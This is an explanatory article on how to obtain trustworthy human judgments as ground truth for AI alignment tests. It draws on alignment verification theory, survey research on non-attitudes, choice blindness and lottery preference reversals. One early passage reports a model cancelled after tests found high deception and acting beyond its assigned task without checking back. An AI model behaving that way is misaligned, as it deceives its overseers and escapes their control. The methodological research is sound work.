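# Eliciting reliable human judgments as ground truth for alignment checks

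## What an alignment check asks of people

An alignment check tests whether an AI system's behaviour or preferences match what a person or group of people wants. The tester puts the system in a situation, or asks it to choose between outcomes, and compares the result with a standard. People supply this standard by judging, for example, which reply was honest or which of two routes a robot should have taken. The judgments that the tester treats as correct are the check's ground truth. If they are wrong, a system that matches them still scores as aligned.

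Experimental economists have long faced a similar difficulty. When they ask people to choose between lotteries or price them, the answers depend partly on how they ask. Other researchers study paid annotators who judge AI outputs. Little published work connects these two areas of research, so applying findings about lotteries to judgments of AI behaviour usually requires inference.

Companies already act on the results of alignment checks. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model, which had scored poorly on alignment tests (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*). The company saw high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond the assigned task without checking back for directions (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). No instrument measures either of these, and how much initiative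 is too much depends on what the people who set the task wanted.

*Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) used human ratings to check the scores given by an AI judge. The study put 24 models through 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours. In one scenario, a user with a flawed business plan claims to have worked at a startup accelerator, and the model passes if it stands by its criticism. The judge, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, was itself one of the 24 models. It scored every response from 1 to 5, with 4 or more counting as a pass. Petrova and Burden then recruited 50 people to score 50 of the transcripts on the same scale, with five people scoring each transcript. The average human score correlated closely with the judge's score (0.84), but when the scores were sorted into pass, borderline and fail, the two agreed on only 70% of the transcripts. The human raters also differed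 most on the borderline cases. The standard deviation of their scores was 0.33 points for failures and 1.01 points for borderline cases, which is about the same as the one-point gap between borderline and a pass.

### Questions for the person and questions for the machine

The scenarios in that study are test questions, which the tester asks the AI system to find out how it behaves. The request to score a transcript is an elicitation query, which the tester asks a person to obtain ground truth. A bad answer to a test question counts against one AI system, but a bad answer to an elicitation query makes the check itself less accurate and so affects the score of every system that takes it. Testing more systems doesn't correct this error.

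If automated evaluators only grade one another and two of them disagree, nobody can tell from the disagreement which is right, so *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) included a human reference standard. Two annotators gave three yes-or-no labels to each of 120 recorded episodes of AI agents at work, without seeing any automated verdict. Even after meeting to fix the meaning of one criterion, they disagreed on at least one label in 62 episodes, which they settled in a second meeting with written reasons. That is a large number for yes-or-no questions, though it may overstate how often people would differ over ordinary episodes, because the episodes were chosen partly by where the automated evaluators disagreed.

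Such disagreement also affects how to interpret an AI judge's score. *PromptOps* (2026) recommends comparing the judge's agreement with people to people's agreement with one another. A judge that agrees with the annotators 80% of the time looks poor if they agree with each other 95% of the time, but about as good as can be expected if they agree with each other 80% of the time.

### Alignment within a tolerance

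Brown, Schneider and colleagues gave the first formal statement of the problem in *Value Alignment Verification* (2021). They say they were the first, to their knowledge, to define and analyse it, and a later dissertation, *Aligning Robot Navigation Behaviors with Human Intentions and Preferences* (2024), also credits them with introducing it formally. Their check is modelled on a driving test. A person can give any agent a short list of questions to tell whether it is aligned.

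The definition needs three ideas. A reward function is a rule that gives each state of the world a number for how good it is to the person. A policy is a rule for what the agent does in each state. The value of a policy, starting from a given state, is the total reward it can expect to collect from there on, with later rewards usually counting for somewhat less. An agent is then ε-value aligned (ε is the Greek letter epsilon) if

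V(best policy, s) − V(agent's policy, s) ≤ ε, for every state s,

where both values use the human's reward function. In words: wherever the agent starts, it loses at most ε compared with the best that anyone could do by the person's own standard. The number ε is the tolerance, and setting it to zero demands exact alignment.

This definition applies to every state, so an agent that does well on average but badly in one rare situation does not qualify. It also concerns how well the agent behaves by the person's standards, not whether its reward function has the same numbers as the person's. Infinitely many reward functions lead to the same best policy, so a difference in the numbers does not by itself prove misalignment.

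An alignment test can pass a misaligned agent, meaning one that loses more than ε somewhere (a false pass), or fail an aligned agent (a false fail). A tester could eliminate false passes by failing every agent, or false fails by passing every agent. Brown and colleagues therefore ask the tester to find the smallest set of test questions that keeps the probability of each error below its own chosen limit.

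Both limits take the human's reward function as given. If the tester has written down the wrong one, a test can stay within both limits and still certify agents that the human would reject.

### The island

Brown and colleagues illustrate the idea with an island gridworld, a toy environment of square cells through which an agent moves one cell at a time. The goal cell is worth +50, each ordinary cell −1 and each water cell −50, so the best policy takes a short, dry route to the goal. Ignoring the discount on later rewards, an agent that crosses two unnecessary ordinary cells loses 2 points, and one that crosses a water cell instead of an ordinary one loses 49. With a tolerance of 5 points, only the first agent counts as aligned.

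Two test questions are enough to verify any rational agent on this island. Each shows the agent a pair of routes and asks which it prefers. The first tests whether the agent would rather finish at the goal than visit more ordinary cells, and the second whether it would rather cross ordinary cells than water. Two questions are enough because every agent's reward function here consists of three weights, one each for the goal, ordinary cells and water. Each of the two preferences corresponds to an inequality on those weights. Any agent whose weights satisfy both inequalities will make only moves that are also best under the person's reward function, including in cells that the test never showed.

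A few questions are enough only if three assumptions about the agent hold. It must be rational, meaning that it acts to maximise some reward function, its answers must reflect that function, and the function must use the same features (goal, ordinary cell, water) as the person's. Brown and colleagues prove that without the assumption of rationality, a tester who can only sample the agent's actions cannot verify exact alignment with any finite number of questions. Their counterexample is an agent that moves at random. If one move in four is right, this agent gets ten questions in a row right about once in a million attempts, and more questions reduce that chance but never to zero.

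The assumption about the person, that the tester knows the human's reward function exactly, is just as strong. On the island this seems harmless, since hardly anyone would want the agent in the water. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) criticises a similar test, a game in which an agent must learn to throw a rubbish bag into a bin rather than into another agent's path. No other behaviour in that game could count as aligned from anyone's point of view, so success there is weak evidence about harder cases. The review also repeats an earlier complaint that researchers have seldom tested value alignment systems with actual people.

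The island example also raises the harder question of how long a detour is worth taking to avoid one water cell. The numbers imply that forty extra cells are worth it and sixty are not. Someone who sincerely wants the agent to stay dry may not know whether the limit is forty-nine cells or two hundred. On an island large enough for such detours, the answer would determine which agents are aligned.

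### People who can only answer questions

Brown and colleagues call a person's values explicit if the person can write down the reward function, and implicit if they can only give evidence of it, such as by stating a preference between two options. Most people's values are implicit, and for these cases Brown and colleagues propose a procedure that infers the reward function from the person's preferences. Any such inference needs a model of how a person's answers arise from what they want.

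The usual model supposes that people tend to choose the better option and make mistakes more often when the options are close. For a choice between A and B it is

P(choose A) = 1/(1 + exp(−β(u(A) − u(B)))).

Here u(A) and u(B) are what the options are worth to the person, exp is the exponential function, and β (beta) measures how reliably the person picks the better one. When β is zero, the person chooses at random. As β grows, the person gets closer to always choosing the better option. When β is 1, someone who values A one point more than B chooses A 73% of the time, and a gap of three points raises this to 95%.

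The formula goes back to the psychologists Roger Shepard and Duncan Luce in the late 1950s, and economists and AI researchers use it widely. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) extends it well beyond comparisons. For instance, someone who switches a robot off has chosen that over letting it continue, and the choice is evidence about the reward function. The paper also derives the formula by assuming that people settle for an option that is good enough on average. A person with a lower standard has a lower β.

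The model describes random error, which is variation in answers that averages out over many questions or people. Suppose that 25 people all value A one point above B and answer independently, each choosing A with probability 73%. The majority will favour A about 99 times in 100. The ground truth can therefore be good even when individual answers are quite unreliable, provided that the tester can collect enough of them.

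A systematic shift occurs when format, wording or setting pushes answers in one direction, and averaging does not remove it. Suppose the question's wording makes each of the same 25 people see B as two points better than it is. Each then chooses A with a probability of only 27%, so the majority is wrong about 99 times in 100, and recruiting more people makes a wrong majority even more likely.

Such shifts can have many sources. In the *Cognitive Science* part of its research agenda, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists limited attention, cognitive biases and moral blind spots among the reasons human judges may introduce systematic error. The question can also be ambiguous. Someone comparing two recordings of an agent may judge either the outcome or the quality of the agent's decisions, and these can differ, as when a foolishly bought lottery ticket wins. *Models of human preference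 for learning reward functions* (2022) suggests that people may be able to express either kind of preference, and that training or interface design may influence which one they give.

No value of β fixes this. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022), simulated people choose noisily according to a biased idea of what the options are worth, and no β above zero makes the formula fit their choices when it is applied to their true reward function. Using the formula anyway can lead a robot to infer the wrong reward. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a short-sighted person in a gridworld who heads for a nearby reward because they look only a few steps ahead and miss a distant one. A robot that assumes this person is merely noisy concludes that the nearby reward must be worth nearly as much as the distant one. Across that paper's simulations, using the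 wrong model of the person's errors did far more damage than the differences between kinds of irrationality.

A consistent answer need not be correct. If someone answers the same question the same way ten times, the formula assigns a high β and counts the answer as trustworthy, but a steady bias would produce the same ten answers. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) describes how, when a bias repeatedly keeps a person from choosing the option they prefer, an observer can wrongly conclude that they don't prefer it. People can also agree on a wrong answer. In a well-known example, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman called Linda, a former philosophy student concerned with social justice, and asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. Most people pick the second, which cannot be more probable,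 since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, try to fix the formula by letting β vary from answer to answer. An AI judge estimates the probability that a bias lies behind each answer, and a higher probability lowers β, so the answer counts for less. Models trained this way favoured biased responses less often, even when the biased response was the marked preference in three out of four comparisons. This is encouraging, but the researchers simulated the biased answers and used test items, such as the Linda problem, for which they already had an unbiased answer. A tester who asks how much initiative an AI assistant should take has no such answer, and has to look for other signs of a shift, such as a person choosing A over B and then putting a higher price on B. Horter and colleagues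 also assume that people have a true preference which the bias obscures. If a person had no view about the assistant's initiative before being asked, giving some of their answers less weight will not uncover one.

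## Finding out whether people hold a judgment at all

People often answer questions on which they have no opinion. The political scientist Philip Converse reported this in 1964, using interviews in which researchers had asked the same Americans the same policy questions three times, about two years apart. On a typical question, only about 65% of people took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 50% expected if they had tossed a coin. The first answers were also as good as the second at predicting the third. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the second answers should have been better predictors.

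Converse's explanation was that each question divided the public into people with a fixed opinion and people who answered at random every time. This model fitted the answers almost perfectly on the question of whether government or private business should provide housing and electric power, and he estimated that fewer than one person in five had an opinion on it. People who had raised an issue unprompted elsewhere in the interview answered questions about it much more consistently, so bad wording was probably not the main cause of the inconsistency. Converse called the random answers non-attitudes, a term that the biographical article *Philip Converse* traces to a 1970 essay.

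His figures also show why asking a question twice is a weak test. Suppose six people in twenty have an opinion and the other fourteen guess between two sides each time. The six repeat their answers and, on average, seven of the fourteen match by luck, so seven of the thirteen people who look consistent are guessing.

### Four kinds of answer

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply this research to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a widely used method of training AI models on people's ratings and choices. They are inferring that findings about voters extend to annotators, and they concede that people probably have real preferences when one AI reply is clearly better than another. They expect more trouble with questions about values or unfamiliar subjects. They distinguish four kinds of answer, and the designer of a check needs to handle each one differently.

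A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no view on the question but responds to be cooperative or to finish the task. Better wording cannot elicit a judgment the person doesn't hold, so the designer should exclude the answer or give it little weight, and consider whether the question belongs in the check.

A constructed preference is one that a person forms while answering a question, out of whatever the question brings to mind. *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) reviews decades of experiments that support this account, at least for complex and unfamiliar options such as careers or surgical treatments. The person who wants a robot to stay dry, but has never considered how long a detour is worth taking, would also form that preference only when asked.

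Constructed preferences still carry some information. If someone chooses A over B in 75% of contexts, Ghafouri and colleagues accept that as a weak preference, as long as the variation comes from relevant considerations rather than the wording or order of the options. Slovic endorses the view that people who elicit such values are more like architects than archaeologists, helping to build a defensible judgment rather than uncover a finished one. The designer's job is to improve the question, which for an alignment check might mean giving people the main considerations and time to weigh them. The resulting ground truth depends on the procedure, so another reasonable procedure might give a different answer.

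A measurement artifact comes from how the question works or how someone uses it. For example, an annotator might misunderstand the scale or not read the reply. Clearer instructions or more careful annotators can fix this.

A settled preference (a "genuine preference" in the paper) stays much the same over time and across equivalent wordings. It also fits the person's related views and helps predict what they do. It can therefore serve as ground truth. When two people's settled preferences conflict, the designer has a real disagreement to represent, and averaging would hide it.

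### Similar items, different scores

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for unstable answers in two published datasets. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people from 75 countries talked with 21 language models. They scored each reply by moving a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and the software recorded its position as a number from 1 to 100 without showing it to them. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 requests to an AI system from 0 to 100. A question about the weather in Seattle marked the bottom of the scale, and a request for help with child trafficking marked the top.

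Ghafouri and colleagues compared the scores that one person had given to two similar items, and counted them as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points, about one standard deviation of the shifts in both datasets. They measured similarity with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model assigns to texts so that related texts get similar numbers. Identical texts have a similarity of 1, and the cut-off was 0.9 for PRISM and 0.7 for PluriHarms, where nobody rated the same request twice. The scores were inconsistent in 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%).

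Neither percentage shows how often people contradict themselves. Li and colleagues produced the PluriHarms requests by having a language model write eleven versions of each original request, from harmless to plainly harmful, and they allowed up to two versions of the same original into the final set. Two similar requests may therefore differ in harm by design. The 673 pairs of scores also come from only seven pairs of requests, and Ghafouri and colleagues judge that one request really is worse than the other in four of them. Those four pairs supply 392 of the 673 pairs of scores. In one of the four, for example, one request asks how a school records grades, and the other asks what personal details it keeps on its pupils.

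The PRISM figure has a similar problem. In about half of the 136 inconsistent pairs, the two replies were not identical, so the person may have had a reason to score them differently. An appendix also gives a rate of 54.9% for PRISM, using the same similarity cut-off but 43,933 pairs. The larger set may include different models' replies to a single prompt, which people would naturally score differently.

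A stricter comparison left 44 cases in which one person had given two scores at least 15 points apart to the same reply from the same model to the same prompt. The average difference was 35 points. One person gave a model's polite response to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the cases (57%) as non-attitudes, 14 (32%) as constructed preferences and 4 (9%) as measurement artifacts. They saw the remaining case as a real view that had not yet settled. In one of the constructed preferences, a person gave scores of 87 and 54 to a noncommittal reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which could seem either balanced or evasive. One of the artifacts involved a reply that only repeated the user's prompt but once scored 91.

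These labels are the researchers' own interpretations, as they acknowledge. They assigned them partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about the content, which largely explains why all 18 greetings and similar exchanges were labeled non-attitudes. Someone who scores a greeting at 50 and then at 100 may think it acceptable both times but not know where "acceptable" belongs on the slider. Kirk and colleagues warn that this kind of scale adds noise to a person's ratings. Their participants also scored up to four replies together, and a plain greeting looks better beside a faulty reply than beside a charming one. The 44 cases had all already failed the 15-point test, so the percentages don't measure how common non-attitudes are.

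### Equivalent requests in different words

The other three PluriHarms pairs test the effect of wording, because Ghafouri and colleagues judged the two requests in each pair to be equally harmful. In 16.7% of the 281 observations, the same person's two scores differed by more than 30 points.

| Subject of the two requests | Mean harm score, first version | Mean harm score, second version | People whose scores differ by more than 30 points |
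|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

In the app pair, more than a fifth of people changed their scores by over 30 points, but the changes nearly cancelled out, as random errors would. In the reactor pair, the average score fell by 15 points, which looks like a systematic shift. One person scored the first reactor request at 100 and the second at 0.

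The shift can be attributed to wording alone only if the two requests mean the same thing to the people who rate them. The first asks how to override the boron controls and ignore alarms. The second asks for a plan to maximise power by changing boron levels and suppressing automatic shutdown. An engineer may see that both make the same dangerous request, while someone who knows nothing about reactors may think the second is about efficiency. A single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent, and three pairs are too few to estimate how much wording affects harm ratings in general. A follow-up survey by Ghafouri and colleagues found a statistically significant shift in one of two pairs, but it had only 15 participants.

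In the four pairs where one request was supposed to be worse, 7.9% of observations scored the two requests in the wrong order by more than 15 points. One person gave 100 to a request for a story about children tormenting a cat and 6 to a more graphic version. A moral view is unlikely to explain those scores, but the person may have briefly confused the two ends of the scale.

### Inattention, noise and large samples

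Carelessness, rather than a lack of opinions, would explain many erratic scores. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the inconsistencies persist among annotators who pass attention checks and score clear cases consistently, but they give no separate figures for those people. Some of their examples, such as the 91 for a repeated prompt, look very much like inattention. The cause matters because shorter sessions may help annotators who are tired, but will not help those who have no view on a topic such as reactor safety.

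Another reply is that better statistical models can account for the inconsistency, for example by giving each person and each question a separate β (the measure of how reliably people pick the better option). This would work in principle for non-attitudes, which would get a β of zero. Ghafouri and colleagues object that such a model would still blur the difference between answers that contain no information and answers that are informative only under a particular wording. The objection is sound for systematic shifts, which β cannot represent. Testers would also usually need to repeat questions to tell a low β from an unusual opinion, so they would still have to check for consistency.

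Large samples only partly help. Averaging removed the effect of wording in the app pair but not in the reactor pair, and even random answers can mislead. Suppose that in Converse's example of twenty people, all six with an opinion favour the same side, and the other fourteen guess and split evenly. Reported support is then 65%. The majority verdict is right, but the tester will think that 35% of people disagree when nobody with an opinion does. If nobody has an opinion, a large sample gives a result very close to 50%, which looks the same as an evenly divided public. Ghafouri and colleagues also have evidence that the errors in PluriHarms do not cancel out, since removing the less consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests.

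### People who defend the reply they rejected

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether annotators notice when their choices are swapped. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of AI replies and picked the better one. After each of ten of these comparisons, they saw one reply on a new page and were asked to explain why they had chosen it. In four of those ten cases, it was the reply they had rejected. People pointed out the swap in only 18 of the 200 trials, so 91% went undetected, and 39 of the 50 participants missed all four. Psychologists call this choice blindness. In the original experiment, which used photographs of faces, people missed 87% of the swaps.

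Someone who fails to notice a swap may still have had a good reason for their original choice. To report a swap, they have to remember a text that has just disappeared, with no label or second reply for comparison, and then trust their memory over what is on the page. Nine participants reported nothing during the task but described the swaps in a questionnaire afterwards.

The explanations people wrote also suggest that their original judgments partly persisted. Wu used language models to trace the content of each explanation and checked the results by hand. In 69 of the 200 trials, the explanation matched the reply the person originally chose, even though the other one was on the screen. It matched the substituted reply in 42 trials and was too vague to trace in 71. In the remaining 18, the person had noticed the swap.

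The first choices also agreed with the labels already in the dataset 56.1% of the time. This is poor agreement, but random guessing would very rarely do as well across 1,000 choices (it would average 50%, with a standard error of 1.6 points). The choices therefore contained at least a little information about what other annotators prefer. A tester could separately measure how stable the choices were by showing people the same pairs again without any swap, but Wu leaves that for future work.

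The experiment better supports the conclusion that a fluent explanation is weak evidence that its writer holds the judgment. In the 42 trials where the explanation matched the substituted reply, people defended a text that they had rejected moments earlier. Explanations given after undetected swaps were also indistinguishable from genuine ones in length and timing.

### Screens to use before the main study

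The easiest way to find out whether people hold a judgment is to offer a "no opinion" option. Ghafouri and colleagues cite survey research in which adding "I don't know" dramatically changed the distribution of answers, and they advise against penalising annotators who choose it. The option should be separate from "both are equally good", which is a judgment. If many people choose "no opinion" on one question, the tester should rewrite it or find people who know more about the subject. Choosing "no opinion" is also the quickest way through a dull task, so it helps to ask those who choose it for a brief reason.

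Some people will guess even when they can decline, and a short pilot with repeated items can reveal how many. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend putting at least 20 other items between the two appearances of a question, and using separate sessions where possible. They estimate that assessing one annotator takes 15 to 20 repeated items, which is a lot for a short pilot, but a pilot can still identify bad questions. Suppose, as Converse did, that people either have a fixed opinion or guess. If p is the share with an opinion on a yes-or-no question, the share who give the same answer twice is

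s = p + (1 − p)/2, so p = 2s − 1.

If 24 of 30 people repeat their answer, s is 0.8 and the estimate of p is 60%. The margin of error is nearly 30 percentage points, so a pilot of this size can only separate questions that almost everyone can answer from questions on which almost everyone guesses. The estimate of p will be too high if people remember their first answer and repeat it.

The pilot can also include reworded questions. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest pairing "Is this response helpful?" with "Does this response assist the user effectively?" If people give the same answer when a question is repeated but a different one when it is reworded with the same meaning, they are probably constructing their answers on the spot, and the question needs more work.

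Neither method catches people who consistently answer a different question from the one the tester had in mind. Suppose a tester asks whether an AI assistant showed too much initiative when it rebooked a cancelled flight. One person may consider whether it asked permission, and another whether the new flight was convenient. Each could give the same answer every time. The tester should ask a few people in the pilot what "too much initiative" means to them. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviews with 10 to 20 annotators for the most demanding studies. Because people's explanations are unreliable, each person should also judge a case that separates the two readings, such as an assistant that found a convenient flight but booked it without asking. If people read the criterion differently, the tester can replace it with separate questions about permission and the result.

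## Choosing a response format: why choices and prices disagree

People can express a judgment by choosing between two options or by putting a number on each, such as a price. Both formats should rank the options in the same order, but in experiments with lotteries they often don't, and the disagreements are mostly in the same direction. Economists and psychologists call it a preference reversal when a person chooses A over B but gives B the higher price.

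### One pair of bets

In *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007) offered 175 students two bets. The P-bet (P for probability) gave an 81% chance of winning £4, and the $-bet gave a 19% chance of winning £18. Both paid nothing otherwise. Their average payouts were almost the same, £3.24 for the P-bet and £3.42 for the $-bet.

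The students stated the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, and later chose between the two. Of the 76 who chose the P-bet, 49 had asked more for the $-bet. Only 10 of the 99 who chose the $-bet had asked more for the P-bet.

The median initial prices were £5.25 for the $-bet and £3.25 for the P-bet. Suppose a student asks exactly these prices and then chooses the P-bet. Suppose also that a single utility function u assigns every option a number for how good it is to that student.

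1. The choice implies that u(P-bet) > u($-bet).
2. The lowest acceptable price is the sum that is exactly as good as the bet, so u($-bet) = u(£5.25) and u(P-bet) = u(£3.25).
3. More money is better, so u(£5.25) > u(£3.25), and therefore u($-bet) > u(P-bet).

The first and third lines contradict each other, whatever the student's attitude to risk. A cautious person should choose the P-bet and also give it the higher price, and someone who likes long shots should do neither. This assumes that the student has a consistent ranking of all the options, uses the same ranking in both tasks and reports it accurately. Each rival explanation of preference reversals drops one of these assumptions.

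### From the laboratory to a casino

The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported the effect in 1971, from three experiments with students. In the largest, 173 students judged six pairs of bets for imaginary stakes, and 127 of them gave the $-bet the higher price in every pair where they had chosen the P-bet. In the smallest, 14 students played for real money.

Lichtenstein and Slovic then repeated the experiment at the Four Queens casino in Las Vegas, as *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (1972) describes. A professional dealer ran the game, and the players used their own money. In one pair, the P-bet gave ten chances in twelve of winning 9 chips and otherwise lost 3, while the $-bet gave three chances in twelve of winning 91 and otherwise lost 21. Both were worth 7 chips on average. Forty-four people, seven of them casino dealers, completed 53 games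 of one to four hours each. They chose the P-bet in 229 of the 484 favourable pairs analysed, but later priced the $-bet higher in 185 of those 229 cases (81%). When they chose the $-bet, they priced the P-bet higher in only 25 of 255 cases (10%).

The players also judged unfavourable bets, which were mirror images of the favourable ones, so the $-bet now carried a small chance of a large loss. In 85 of the 112 cases (76%) where players chose the $-bet over the P-bet, they still gave it the lower price, which normally meant offering the dealer more to take it away. This result counts against two simple explanations of the effect, that people ask too much out of habit or that they set high prices because they would rather play than sell. Either would have raised the prices of the unfavourable $-bets, but the players set them too low.

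The 76% figure is probably too high, however. Lichtenstein and Slovic left out 182 of the 530 unfavourable pairs, mostly because the player had given one bet a positive price and the other a negative one. The $-bet had the higher price in 134 of the omitted pairs, so those could not have shown the predicted reversal.

In 1979 the economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to eliminate the effect with real payments and stricter controls, but it persisted. Among people who had chosen the P-bet, the share who priced the $-bet higher was 56% without payments and 70% with them, which led to the well-known claim that incentives make reversals stronger. Jacinto Braga disputes this in *Is Preference Reversal Just Stochastic Variation?*. Fewer people chose the P-bet when they were playing for money, and reversals as a share of all decisions fell slightly, from 29% to 26%. The data are therefore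 no good evidence that payment made people less consistent, but they do show that inconsistency remained with payment.

### Random error

People make mistakes in both tasks, and some reversals would occur even if everyone had a fixed ranking. Lichtenstein and Slovic considered this in 1971 with a simple model. A share p of people truly prefer the P-bet. Everyone chooses the wrong bet with probability r and puts the two prices in the wrong order with probability s. A reversal occurs when a person makes one of these mistakes but not both, so the probability of the usual reversal (choosing the P-bet and pricing the $-bet higher) is

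p(1 − r)s + (1 − p)r(1 − s),

and the probability of the opposite one is

(1 − p)(1 − r)s + pr(1 − s).

Subtracting the second from the first leaves (2p − 1)(s − r). If preferences are evenly split (p = 0.5), the difference is zero and both kinds of reversal should be equally common. They were not, and Lichtenstein and Slovic rejected the model. But if preferences are unevenly split, random mistakes alone can produce more reversals of one kind than the other.

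Braga therefore looked for the values of p, r and s that best fit the 1971 data. For the largest experiment they were 0.12, 0.46 and 0. These values would mean that 88% of the students really preferred the $-bet, and that the students chose between the bets almost at random but never put their prices in the wrong order. Even with these odd values, the model fitted badly, and Braga rejected it for all three experiments.

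Braga's second model supposes that people make no mistakes but that their tastes vary from moment to moment. For example, someone might think bet A is worth £1 and bet B £2 in one mood, and £3 and £4 in another. They will always choose B. But because they price each bet separately, they will price A at £3 and B at £2 a quarter of the time if the two moods are equally likely. If moods can vary freely enough, this model reproduces Grether and Plott's counts exactly. But it may require implausible people, such as someone equally likely to value a very safe bet at £1, £3 or £5. When Braga restricted the model to more plausible variation, it failed on all five of the older datasets he tested. He is inclined to conclude that neither model explains preference reversals, though he grants the test isn't conclusive, because there is no agreed standard for how much people's tastes can plausibly vary.

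### Circular preferences

Perhaps some people have no consistent ranking to report. Someone might prefer the $-bet to £4 for certain, £4 to the P-bet, and the P-bet to the $-bet. Such preferences are intransitive, meaning they form a cycle. Answering honestly, this person would price the $-bet above £4 and the P-bet below £4, but choose the P-bet over the $-bet. Regret theory, which supposes that people give extra weight to large differences between what they got and what they could have had, allows such cycles.

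Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman tested this explanation in 1990 by also asking people to choose between each bet and a certain sum of money. If a student prices the $-bet at £5.25 but would rather have £4 than play it, they have overpriced it relative to their own choices. If they would rather play the $-bet than take £4, and would rather take £4 than play the P-bet, their choices are intransitive, because they also chose the P-bet over the $-bet. Tversky and colleagues attributed most reversals to overpricing of the $-bet, some to underpricing of the P-bet, and perhaps 5–10% to intransitive preferences.

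In *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, Loomes and Pogrebna (2017) expressed reservations about these results. Tversky and colleagues had paid people according to which bet they priced higher, so nobody had a financial reason to get the amounts right. Their few preset sums could also miss a circle of preferences that exists only within a narrow range of values, such as between £6 and £7.

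Asking each question only once can also make people's choices look circular when their underlying preferences are not. Suppose that people are equally likely to choose either bet, and that both bets are worth the same to them on average. If they were offered a certain sum somewhat larger than that average value, they would still choose the $-bet 27% of the time but the P-bet only 7% of the time, because their choices about the $-bet are more variable. The probability of a circle in the direction of the usual reversal is then 0.27 × 0.93 × 0.5, or about 12.6%, while the probability of one in the opposite direction is 0.73 × 0.07 × 0.5, or about 2.6%.

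### Stated values and values inferred from choices

Loomes and Pogrebna's solution was to ask the same questions repeatedly. In their second experiment, 184 people considered a P-bet with an 80% chance of £12 and a $-bet with a 25% chance of £50. Each person chose between the two bets eight times. They also chose between each bet and each whole-pound sum from £4 to £11, four times per pairing, with the questions in mixed order. The sum at which someone takes the bet about half the time is an estimate, based only on choices, of what the bet is worth to them.

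Circular preferences were far too rare here to account for the reversals. Only 13 of the 184 people (7%) had inferred values that contradicted their usual choice between the bets. Twelve of those contradictions were in the usual direction, so a few preferences may be truly intransitive.

The same people also valued each bet directly, four times, by moving a slider to the point where they would switch from playing the bet to taking the money. Loomes and Pogrebna tried to make this feel like a choice by avoiding any mention of prices, buying or selling, and by always starting the slider at zero. Yet when they compared each person's median answer with that person's usual choice, they found 117 reversals in the usual direction and one in the other. Of the people they tested, 85 valued the $-bet at more than £12, the most that the P-bet could pay, and still chose the P-bet all eight times.

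| Bet | Average payout | Mean value inferred from choices | Mean value stated directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-bet (80% chance of £12) | £9.60 | £8.18 | £8.87 |
| $-bet (25% chance of £50) | £12.50 | £6.55 | £18.32 |

The inferred value of the $-bet is probably somewhat too low, because the sums on offer stopped at £11 and the method could not record a much higher value. But people chose the $-bet over £11 only 15% of the time, so this limit cannot explain a gap of nearly £12.

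The shift between formats is systematic, so random error is not a good explanation either. Using each person's median answer should have removed much of that error. People who stated a high value for this $-bet also tended to state a high value for a similar one (a rank correlation of 0.92, where 1 means the same order throughout), but the correlation between the stated and inferred values of the same $-bet was only 0.17. Each format produced fairly consistent answers, so a tester who used only one and checked it for consistency would have seen little sign of a problem.

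### Why the large prize gets a high price

Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation was that people who price a bet start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards for the risk, but not far enough. The $-bet needs a larger adjustment, so people overprice it more. When people choose between two bets, they have no such starting point. The explanation also fits the losing bets in the casino. People pricing those bets would start from the large possible loss, so they would rate the $-bet as worse than they did when choosing.

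The simplest version of this explanation predicts that someone who adjusts too little for one bet will do so for the other, but Loomes and Pogrebna found only a weak correlation (0.28) between the values people stated for the $-bet and the P-bet. A related idea, scale compatibility, is that answering in pounds draws people's attention to whatever else is in pounds, so the size of the prize counts for more in a price than in a choice, even if nobody consciously starts from it.

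People may also be unsure what a bet is worth. Any price between nothing and £4 is defensible for the first P-bet above, but for the $-bet the range extends to £18. Someone who picks a price from within each range will often price the $-bet higher. Experimenters can test this explanation by asking people what chance of winning a much larger prize, say £60, would be as good as each bet, instead of asking for a price. A sensible answer for a 70% chance of £15 could be anything up to 70%, but for a 30% chance of £40 it cannot exceed 30%. The P-bet now has the wider range, so reversals should go the other way. Loomes and Pogrebna cite a 2007 experiment by David Butler and Graham Loomes that found some evidence for this kind of imprecision.

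All of these accounts call the $-bet overpriced, meaning that its price is too high relative to people's choices. Loomes and Pogrebna use the word as shorthand and take no position on whether choices or prices reveal people's true preferences. Choices may be distorted too, for example if choosing makes people focus more on the chance of winning something.

### Markets, penalties and experience

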